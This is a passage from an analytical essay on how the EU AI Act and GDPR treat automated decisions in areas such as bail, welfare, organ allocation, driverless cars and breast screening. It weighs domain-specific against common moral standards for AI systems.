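| Driverless car | Article 2(2) and Annex I, Section B | Mostly left to vehicle law | What vehicle law will require |
| Autonomous weapon | Article 2(3) | Excluded | Products with civilian uses too |
| Chat assistant | Articles 50 to 55 | Disclosure and model duties | When it becomes high-risk |

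Bail scores mostly fall outside the ban on crime prediction because the police have already arrested the defendant based on facts linked to a crime. The European Commission treats reoffending scores in criminal courts as high-risk and allows them no exemption, since they involve profiling. But point 6(d) is about offending, so it may not cover the Public Safety Assessment's separate score for the risk that a defendant will miss court. Point 8(a), on AI that helps judges apply the law to the facts, might cover that score instead.

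The Act applies only to AI systems, which Article 3(1) defines as systems that infer from their input how to produce an output. Recital 12 excludes software that only follows rules people wrote. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* confirms that some automated decision systems fall outside the Act. A European Robodebt probably would, because dividing a year's income by 26 involves no inference, even though point 5(a) covers AI used to "reclaim" benefits. Amsterdam's Smart Check would be high-risk because it learned from past investigations, although it only flagged applications for a caseworker. The Act would therefore regulate Smart Check but probably not Robodebt, which was designed with less care and did far more damage.

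The British liver score is also hard to classify. The European Commission counts software that rations home-care hours as high-risk under point 5(a), and rationing livers seems similar. The score might instead be a medical device. If both descriptions fit, the provider follows the assessment procedure in the device law, according to recital 18 of the amendment's official text, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

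For driverless cars, Article 2(2) switches off nearly all of the Act. Recital 27 of the amendment promises that the laws on such products will "in due course" adopt requirements like those in Articles 8 to 15. Until then, a driverless taxi in Munich would answer mainly to vehicle law. (Annex III, point 2, does mention road traffic, but it seems to mean systems that manage traffic, such as signals, and not individual cars.)

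Article 2(3) excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, because EU countries keep control of national security. The exclusion applies only "in so far" as the purpose is military, so a company that sold one model to both an army and the public would presumably still have duties under the Act for the model's civilian uses. But the Act would not govern the army's use of the model to select targets.

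Article 50(1) requires chatbots to make clear that they are machines. No entry in Annex III covers a chatbot company that looks for dangerous users. Point 6 covers systems used by the police or on their behalf, and the European Commission's example is software that searches online posts for potential extremists. Similar software that a chatbot company ran on its own initiative would probably fall outside point 6, though armed police might visit a wrongly flagged user in either case.

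A chatbot can also become high-risk when its purpose changes. Under Article 25(1)(c), a court that turned a chat assistant into a bail adviser would take on the provider's duties. The law firm Freshfields reports that, under the draft guidelines, the original company can't protect itself just by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service. The company's advertising and instructions also matter.

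### Duties before deployment

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them as far as is technically feasible, and test the system against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. Any remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". Article 9(3) limits these duties to risks that better design or information could reasonably reduce, so they might not cover an unavoidable conflict like the one between the two fairness measures for COMPAS.

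Article 10 requires the provider to check its data for bias, and Article 4a lets the provider use sensitive data such as ethnicity for this if nothing else will work. That would help a city find out whether its model treats ethnic groups differently. But Article 10 doesn't specify which measure of fairness to equalise, and in Amsterdam, improving the model for one group made it worse for another.

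The European Commission's *Article 14* requires human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the temptation to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it safely. Article 26(2) requires the deployer, the organisation using the system, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These rules would have helped welfare staff who had no power to depart from a computer's answer, but they can't guarantee that overriding the machine improves the decision. The judge in Dane County was free to ignore the Public Safety Assessment, and seeing it did not significantly change how often the judge was wrong. An overseer needs useful information the machine lacks and time to consider it. Article 14(3) only requires oversight to suit the risk and context, so an agency might argue that one official can oversee hundreds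 of cases a day.

Article 27(1) also requires some deployers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. These are public bodies, private companies providing public services, and firms that use AI to score credit or price life and health insurance. They must describe who may be affected, what could go wrong, who will oversee the system and how people can complain, then send the results to a regulator. The duty covers Annex III systems other than critical infrastructure, but not AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a regulated product.

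### Whether the Act weighs wrongs against benefits

None of these duties requires anyone to show that a system does more good than harm. Suppose one bail score would halve the number of people jailed before trial without increasing crime, while another would change nothing. Both would have to meet the same requirements, which don't include improving on judges working alone. Article 9(5) doesn't specify whether to judge a risk against human decisions, the expected benefits or a fixed limit. For most Annex III uses, Article 43 also lets the provider check its own compliance, so the company selling a score can decide that its remaining risks are acceptable.

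Elsewhere, the Act does require benefits to be weighed. Under Article 7(2)(j), the European Commission must consider how large and likely the benefits are when it considers adding a use to Annex III. It must also consider whether people can opt out, whether they are in a weak position, and whether anyone can reverse the outcome. The Commission does this for a whole type of use, and no one has to repeat it for a particular product.

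Article 5 comes closest to requiring that individual cases be weighed. It bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, but allows exceptions such as finding a kidnapped child or preventing a terrorist attack. Before using the system, police must weigh how serious, likely and widespread the harm would be without it against its effects on everyone's rights. A court or independent authority must normally approve the use. This resembles the threshold view, though the threshold is much lower than a catastrophe, since police may also search for suspects in listed crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years.

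Because the other duties leave out benefits, an agency can't excuse a careless system by promising huge savings, as Australian officials did. But it also means nobody has to check whether the promised benefits exist. Amsterdam learned from a pilot that Smart Check's promised benefits did not, yet a city could comply with Articles 9 and 27 without ever measuring them. The Act also does little to account for the people a useful system would have helped while its provider was completing the paperwork.

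The EU's medical devices regulation shows that a law can require manufacturers to reduce risks and also require the remaining risks to be acceptable when weighed against the benefit to patients.

### The right not to be judged by a machine alone

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, protects people differently, by giving them rights over certain automated decisions. A&O Shearman's *CJEU rules that a credit score constitutes automated decision making* summarises Article 22 as covering decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. People have a right not to be subject to such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, there must be safeguards, usually including the right to have a human step in and to contest the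 result.

Article 22 applies in most areas, whether or not the system counts as AI. It would therefore cover a formula like Robodebt's, at least where no official considered the case. But it once looked easy to avoid, because a company could have a machine produce a score and leave the official decision to someone else.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, made this much harder. A German consumer was refused credit because of a score from the credit agency SCHUFA, and wanted to know the logic behind it and have the data erased, according to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Otherwise, the agency could deny making a decision,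 and the lender could say it didn't know how the score worked. Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duty to comply now falls on the agency as well as the lender.

It can be difficult to tell when someone relies heavily on a score. If a lender's decisions match the score 90% of the time, the lender may be following it, or may have reached the same conclusions independently. The judge in Dane County agreed with the recommendation almost as often without seeing it, so agreement alone would have greatly exaggerated the score's influence. (European bail decisions fall under a separate data-protection law for criminal justice, which has a similar rule.)

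A European patient who was passed over for a liver because someone else ranked higher might have a good argument under the SCHUFA ruling, if surgeons could refuse an offer but not choose a different recipient. A welfare applicant flagged by Smart Check would have a weaker argument, because employees checked the flag, investigated and decided. The AI Act would still cover that applicant. Article 86 also entitles people significantly affected by most Annex III systems to an explanation of the system's role, even if a human made the decision.

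### The 2026 amendment

The high-risk duties for Annex III uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment to the Act has delayed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. It has also delayed the duties for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. The European Commission proposed the changes in November 2025 as part of a wider package to simplify digital law, and the amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The National Law Review (2026) warns companies against treating the delay as a general pause, and the existing bans and model duties still apply.

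The official reason for the delay, given in recital 40 of the amendment, is that technical standards and national regulators weren't ready, so keeping the old date would have made compliance much more expensive. This is a fair point about duties that depend on those standards. A company can hardly be sure its testing is adequate before anyone has defined adequate testing, and some might withdraw useful systems to be safe.

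But that reason doesn't justify all of the delay. A city doesn't need an engineering standard to list the people a welfare model might hurt or to appoint a competent official to oversee it, yet the amendment postponed those duties too. Suppose a model wrongly flags 1,000 people a month and the new duties would halve this. Sixteen months of delay would then mean 8,000 more wrongful investigations. Lawmakers wrote in recital 2 that they wanted to ease compliance without reducing protection, but people affected before the new dates have less protection than they would have had under the original Act.

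Systems already on the market may stay exempt for much longer. Under Article 111(2), the duties apply to them only if their design changes significantly after the start date. A bank could indefinitely keep using a credit model launched in November 2027, and recital 39 lets the provider go on selling new copies of it. This rewards companies for launching early and might discourage them from fixing a serious flaw, if the repair counted as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities, such as welfare agencies, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

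The amendment also added bans that apply from 2 December 2026. Article 5(1)(ba) prohibits AI that makes realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without their explicit consent, often called "nudification". Article 5(1)(bb) prohibits AI that makes child sexual abuse material. Lawmakers described such images as sexual violence and noted that AI enables the abuse at scale. They accepted that the bans restrict free expression and business, but considered the restrictions proportionate.

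These bans depend on what a system produces, whatever its area of use. Under Article 5(1a), nobody may sell an app designed to make such images. A general image generator is also illegal if people can easily and repeatedly use it to make them and it lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. A company therefore doesn't have to prevent every misuse, and recital 12 allows for differences between systems, such as a website its owner controls and an open-source model. This flexibility protects useful image tools, but it leaves regulators and courts to decide how many failures make a generator illegal.

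The bans will protect people only if authorities enforce them. A year after the Act's original bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any action under them, and that responsibility for enforcement was spread across many national bodies.

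## Should each domain be judged separately?

Under the AI Act, a bail score, a driverless taxi and an army's targeting software face very different rules. Lawmakers had practical reasons for this, since vehicle regulators already existed and governments wanted to keep control of their armies. It is less clear whether there is also a moral reason. If different moral principles apply on the road and in a courtroom, we can learn little about one kind of machine by judging another. Otherwise, people wronged by a machine should have much the same protection whoever was using it.

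### The cases compared

The table sets the earlier cases beside a new one, the use of AI to help read breast scans.

| Case | Benefit | Possible wrong | Do those at risk also gain? | Consent | Can errors be undone? | Human baseline | Evidence before wide use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis | Fewer injuries | Hitting someone who would have been safe | Yes, as groups | Passengers only | Often not | Local drivers | Little in public; most came from use |
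| Liver score | Longer lives, fewer deaths on the list | Unjustified low priority | Many do; some young patients lose | None over the ranking | Not after a death | Doctors at each centre | Simulation on past patients |
| Bail scores | Less crime or less jail | Jailing harmless people | Some do | None | Only partly | Judges | Tests on past cases |
| Robodebt | Public savings | False debts | Barely | None | Money yes, deaths no | Officers who checked pay records | Tests with bad results, ignored |
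| Autonomous weapons | Fewer soldiers killed, perhaps fewer civilians | Killing civilians | Only if their own risk falls | None | No | Human soldiers | Almost none in public |
| Chatbot alerts to police | Attacks prevented | False accusations | Slightly | Terms of service at most | Only partly | Staff who review chats | Few realistic tests |
| AI in breast screening | More cancers found, less reading | Missed cancers, needless treatment | Yes | Women can decline screening | False alarms mostly, missed cancers often not | Two radiologists | Large randomised trial |

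Consent rarely changes how we should judge a domain, though it might seem the most important of these differences. Pedestrians never agreed to share the road with either driverless taxis or human drivers. A court can't ask a defendant's permission to consider jail. A woman can decline breast screening, but she then loses its whole benefit, so we can't infer from her attendance that she accepts the software.

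Whether the people at risk also stand to gain matters much more than the domain, so a city can justify driverless taxis to pedestrians more easily than Australia could justify Robodebt to people with irregular work.

Deliberate harm, such as jailing someone, also needs more justification than accidental harm. Someone might therefore count a crash that a machine causes as three times as bad as one it prevents, but an unjustified detention it causes as ten times as bad as one it prevents. A machine that prevented five wrongs for each one it caused would then be acceptable on the road but not in court.

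The table doesn't show whether anyone has time to check a decision before it causes harm, and this difference often decides the matter. A welfare agency usually has time to check, but nobody can review what a car does when it is about to crash. Where a check is possible, the only benefit officials can credit to the system is what they save by skipping the check.

These differences don't exactly follow the borders between domains, because the verdict also depends on what an automated result is used for. A wrong pretrial score does far more damage when it leads to jail than when it leads to a court reminder, and a mismatch in tax records does more damage when it becomes a debt than when it prompts an investigation.

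### A trial before wide use

A Swedish trial of AI in breast screening shows what good evidence can look like. Two radiologists read every mammogram in the standard Swedish procedure. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this double reading or to screening with AI, according to Science Media Centre España's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026). AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that a commercial program rated the scans of each woman in the AI group for cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans rated 1 to 9, and two read those rated 10.

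A radiologist looked at every scan. The program largely decided which women got a second reader, and most women in its group no longer had one.

Jessie Gommers and colleagues published the full results in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for those without it. If AI made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that the gain held across age groups and breast densities. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer got the all-clear, so roughly 790 women in each had a false alarm.

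The other main result was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, according to HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026). This 12% fall amounts to about 82 women instead of 93, a difference that could easily be chance, though ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents it as a benefit of the program. The researchers designed the trial to test whether AI was worse than double reading by more than a set margin, and they found that it was not.

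The program is attractive to a health service short of radiologists. If one radiologist with AI does at least as well as two without it, the service can screen the same number of women with less work. ecancer reports that interim results showed a 44% cut in reading workload.

The increase in detected cancers may overstate the benefit of AI. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, a difference of 76, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared before the next screening with AI. Some of the other additional cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and finding them early may have spared the women harsher treatment. Some might never have made anyone ill, in which case the women had surgery or drugs they didn't need. Both kinds raise the detection rate, and only longer follow-up can distinguish them.

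An average can also improve while one group becomes worse off. Suppose a tenth of the women with cancer belonged to a group in which detection fell from 74% to 60%. If detection among the rest rose to about 83%, the overall figure would still be 80.5%. The trial's results for age and breast density make this less likely, but a group can be disadvantaged for some other reason, such as having unusual scans after earlier surgery. False-alarm rates could also be equal even if different women got the false alarms.

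The verdict also doesn't extend to all AI screening. Hall (2026) notes in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* that the researchers tested one product, version 1.7.0 of the program Transpara. The trial supports replacing the second reader for most women in a programme like Sweden's, but it doesn't show what would happen without the first reader.

Not all other domains can meet this standard. An army can't randomly assign battles to humans and machines, and a taxi company needs years of driving to measure its death rate because deaths are rare. But the Australian government could easily have taken 1,000 files, averaged the incomes in half of them and checked the rest properly. How much evidence it is reasonable to demand depends partly on how hard the evidence is to get, so agencies that could easily run a trial have little excuse for deploying a system without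 one.

### Reasons to judge by domain

Formosa and Ryan want people to ask which sort of machine is appropriate, in which context and for what purpose, rather than argue for or against artificial moral agents in general. For example, the same companion robot could pose different risks to different users. An adult can enjoy it while knowing that its emotions are pretence, but a small child may believe they are real and grow attached to the robot in a way that makes it harder to bond with people. If the user is old and isolated, relatives may also treat the robot as an excuse to stay away.

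Sometimes we can change a machine's surroundings instead of the machine, which Scott Robbins calls envelopment. A dishwasher works inside a box, so it can't hit anyone, unlike a humanoid robot washing plates at a sink. Robbins suggests that driverless cars would need special zones closed to pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers. Formosa and Ryan, replying to Robbins and other critics, object that this would leave everyone outside the zones with human drivers, who are more dangerous, and that a breakdown or a stray animal could still force a hard choice inside them. They are probably right about cars. But enclosing a system is often the best answer when little is lost by it, as when Anthropic cut its test models off from the live internet.

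Formosa and Ryan concede that they have laid only the groundwork for an account of when a human should stay in the loop. Without such an account, an appeal to context can support almost any verdict. An agency with many cases and few staff, like the Australian welfare department, could say that this made its context special.

Linda Eggert makes a more ambitious claim, which she calls double divergence. She thinks humans follow the same principles about harming others at home, on the road and in war, though some philosophers dispute this. But she argues that machines need different principles for different jobs. A self-driving car should minimise harm overall, while an autonomous weapon should attack only people who have made themselves liable to attack. Both sets of principles also differ from those for a human doing the same job. Drivers are allowed to favour themselves in ways that a car's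 software perhaps is not. A terrified soldier who shoots a civilian by mistake may have an excuse, but a machine never does, so she concludes that the principles for weapons must be stricter than those for soldiers.

The point about excuses doesn't quite work, because an excuse reduces blame without making the act permissible. The soldier has still broken the rule against shooting civilians, and the weapon could be under the same rule even though only the soldier can have an excuse for breaking it. The contrast between cars and weapons also looks like one principle applied to different facts. If it is wrong to harm people who have kept their right not to be harmed, that principle protects nearly everyone on an ordinary road but may not protect enemy soldiers in war. Eggert's argument still gives engineers a good reason not to copy human permissions into machines, and to write different rules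 for cars and weapons, but it doesn't show that the underlying moral principles are different in war.

Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, questions whether machines can act well, because doing so takes moral sensitivity, the practical skill of noticing which features of a situation matter and how. Graff argues that nobody can write this skill down as a complete set of rules, largely because human relationships are too varied. Suppose a care robot's patient refuses his medicine. Whether the robot should tell his family depends on how clearly he is thinking and how overbearing they are, and people can be overbearing in countless ways.

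A machine that learns from examples doesn't need a rulebook, but it may learn the wrong lesson. Graff imagines a robot that has learned to stop a forgetful patient from buying food with gluten. It might instead have learned to stop the patient from buying anything shaped like bread, including gluten-free loaves that the shop later starts selling. People can explain such a mistake to one another and check whether the explanation was understood, but Graff says they can only retrain a machine and hope that this corrects the mistake.

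That last argument is weaker than it was, because people now correct language models in ordinary words and ask them to imagine somebody else's position. But a model that gives a good answer may still act badly, so caution remains reasonable.

Graff concludes that artificial moral agents fit best in restricted domains where people can list nearly all the relevant facts and say exactly how each one counts. Two rules of thumb help identify these domains. The decision should belong to public morality, meaning that someone makes it on behalf of a public body or a company serving the public, and it should be one where we don't want officials to use personal discretion. Rationing treatment after a disaster fits, since most countries already use checklists or decision trees for it. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows where officials need discretion. Between 2004 and 2019 the tax office falsely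 accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, mostly over innocent paperwork errors, partly because officials had too little freedom to look at individual cases.

Both rules of thumb can mislead. Robodebt failed even though working out a welfare debt is a public task and few people want officials to use discretion about arithmetic. Its formula used false figures for people's fortnightly income, a fault that has little to do with moral sensitivity. Bail does call for discretion, yet in Utah a score seems to have led judges to spare some defendants cash bail without increasing crime. Graff accepts that such rules give only provisional reasons. Driving may call for personal discretion too, but Graff thinks the lives that driverless cars save could justify them anyway, and wants people to decide carefully about each domain separately.

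### What separate verdicts can miss

One objection to judging each domain separately is that the same moral principles apply everywhere. Nobody should punish a person without evidence, whether the punishment is a debt, a night in jail or a police raid. The same principle can also lead to different answers in different cases. A doctor may prescribe a drug with severe side effects for cancer but not for a headache, because the benefit to the patient must justify the risk.

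Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, object to the idea of a moral agent confined to one domain. Someone can play chess brilliantly and be a terrible person, because winning at chess is a limited goal, while being good involves the whole of a person's life. In their view, a machine that makes good choices only in triage is therefore not a moral agent. This matters less for deciding whether to use the machine, since an injured patient needs treatment whether or not the machine is a moral agent. But the objection does draw attention to cases that extend beyond one domain. A patient might ask the triage machine to give his place to his wife, a request that the designers of a medical checklist may never have considered.

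Whoever draws the borders between domains also often has an interest in where they fall. A company could sell a chatbot as a wellness companion to avoid the rules for medical devices, even though its customers use it to decide whether to see a doctor. Under the AI Act, providers can judge for themselves whether some listed systems are exempt. Sison and Redín ask how anyone should decide which people and domains get these machines. Borders would be harder to manipulate if they depended on what could happen to a person, such as losing their liberty, home or life, rather than on what the seller calls the product.

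The same general-purpose model can be used in several domains, even if each domain is judged separately. Suppose banks, landlords, employers and a welfare agency all use one model that scores people with gaps in their work history too low. Each wrongly turns away 10% of applicants, and each regulator considers that tolerable. If the four systems made unrelated mistakes, only one person in 10,000 would be wrongly rejected by all four. With a shared flaw, it could be as many as one in ten. Among a million people who applied to all four, that would raise the number rejected everywhere from 100 to as many as 100,000. No regulator would see this by looking only at its own domain.

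Some effects on moral thinking could also build up this way. A hospital ethics committee, a school, a newspaper and a charity might each reasonably ask a model to help draft their reasoning. If they all use the same model, they may overlook the same considerations and stop correcting one another, though each still finds the advice helpful. Formosa and Ryan say that machines will erode people's moral skills only if their use becomes widespread. If so, reviewing each domain separately could approve every use and miss a harm that only the combined uses would cause.

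Kenward and Sinclair (2021), in *Machine morality, moral progress, and the looming environmental disaster*, worry that moral machines will hold back moral progress. People trust machines that agree with them, so companies will tend to build in prevailing values. People who rely on these machines will be less open to the minority views that social movements have used to change minds. Kenward and Sinclair compare this to English employment law, where rules written for masters and servants outlived that relationship because later laws built on them.

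Building in more progressive values might not help. Somebody would have to choose those values for everyone else, which raises a legitimacy problem. Kenward and Sinclair also expect users to resent the advice. People tend to belittle anyone who seems to claim the moral high ground and to discount the opinions of outsiders, and a machine is an outsider. Climate change is their example of why delay could be dangerous. Many Europeans say they care a great deal about the environment but do much less than protecting it requires. A machine that reflected their behaviour could reassure them that they were already doing enough.

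The argument is plausible, but much of the evidence is indirect. It comes from studies of how people respond to other people, and Kenward and Sinclair admit that there was little direct data because few machines were making moral decisions. People now commonly get moral advice from chatbots, but that alone doesn't show whether chatbots slow moral change or speed it up. A model could also introduce someone to an argument that none of their friends would make. The liver score's five-year limit is a small example of an old choice that persisted, though a review eventually recommended a different score.

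### Common questions, separate answers

A middle position is to ask the same questions in every domain, accept different answers and keep a few universal limits. The first question could be whether to use a machine at all. Sison and Redín argue that the existence of artificial moral agents would create no duty to use them, just as governments that own landmines and nuclear weapons have no duty to deploy them. They add that the split-second choices Formosa and Ryan describe arise only because people put self-driving cars on the road, which the law could forbid.

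They are right that people have a choice, but refusing a machine can also lead to deaths. They were too ready to expect the pressure to fade, noting in 2021 that Uber and Lyft had sold their stakes in driverless cars and that forecasts for the transformation had moved to 30 years. Waymo's growth since then shows how quickly such forecasts can become outdated. Landmines are a poor comparison for a machine with Waymo's safety record, but a reasonable one for a weapon that nobody has shown can spare civilians.

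The other common questions come from the differences that changed the verdicts. What would happen to the same people without the machine? Does anyone face more risk so that others can gain? Can someone check the decision before it does harm, and correct it afterwards? Would the available evidence have revealed a serious failure, even one that affected only a small group?

A school might propose using a language model to read pupils' essays for signs that they may harm themselves. Teachers already notice some of these pupils and miss others. The pupils at risk of a false alarm are also the ones who might benefit, and a counsellor could talk to a flagged pupil the same day. The district could test the model in half of its schools first. Together, these points make a reasonable case for a trial. If the school sent the flags straight to the police, most of this assessment would change, although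 the domain, the model and the essays would be the same.

Limits that hold everywhere are harder to find. Requiring a human to make every decision would ban driverless taxis, and it wouldn't have helped Australians whose debts an official calculated by hand with the same formula. A requirement to test every system in a randomised trial would be impossible to follow in war.

Three more modest limits work better. Nobody should accuse or punish a person solely because of a machine's output when they could reasonably obtain evidence about that person. Anyone who suffers serious harm, or their family, should be able to find out what happened and challenge it. And people running a system should stop or repair it when their own evidence shows that it is wronging people. The details can vary by domain. Rescuers may have to explain a triage decision afterwards, and an army may need to keep some facts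 secret for a time. Ending the use of a flawed liver score overnight could be worse than keeping it while a replacement is built, but that doesn't excuse leaving the problem unaddressed for years.

All of these limits apply to humans as well as AI. An official who demanded money without evidence or hid a known error would break them, which is a good reason to think the limits don't depend on the domain.

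Asking the same questions in every domain won't help if the people answering are dishonest, as some Australian officials were with Cabinet, so someone outside the agency has to be able to check the answers. Someone also has to look for problems across domains. Regulators could keep a shared record of serious errors, listed by model, so that a bank's complaint and a landlord's complaint about the same flaw would appear together. This record would not show changes in people's moral thinking, because no single decision would look like an error. Detecting those changes would take studies that followed people for several years and compared those who often asked a model for moral advice with similar people who did not.
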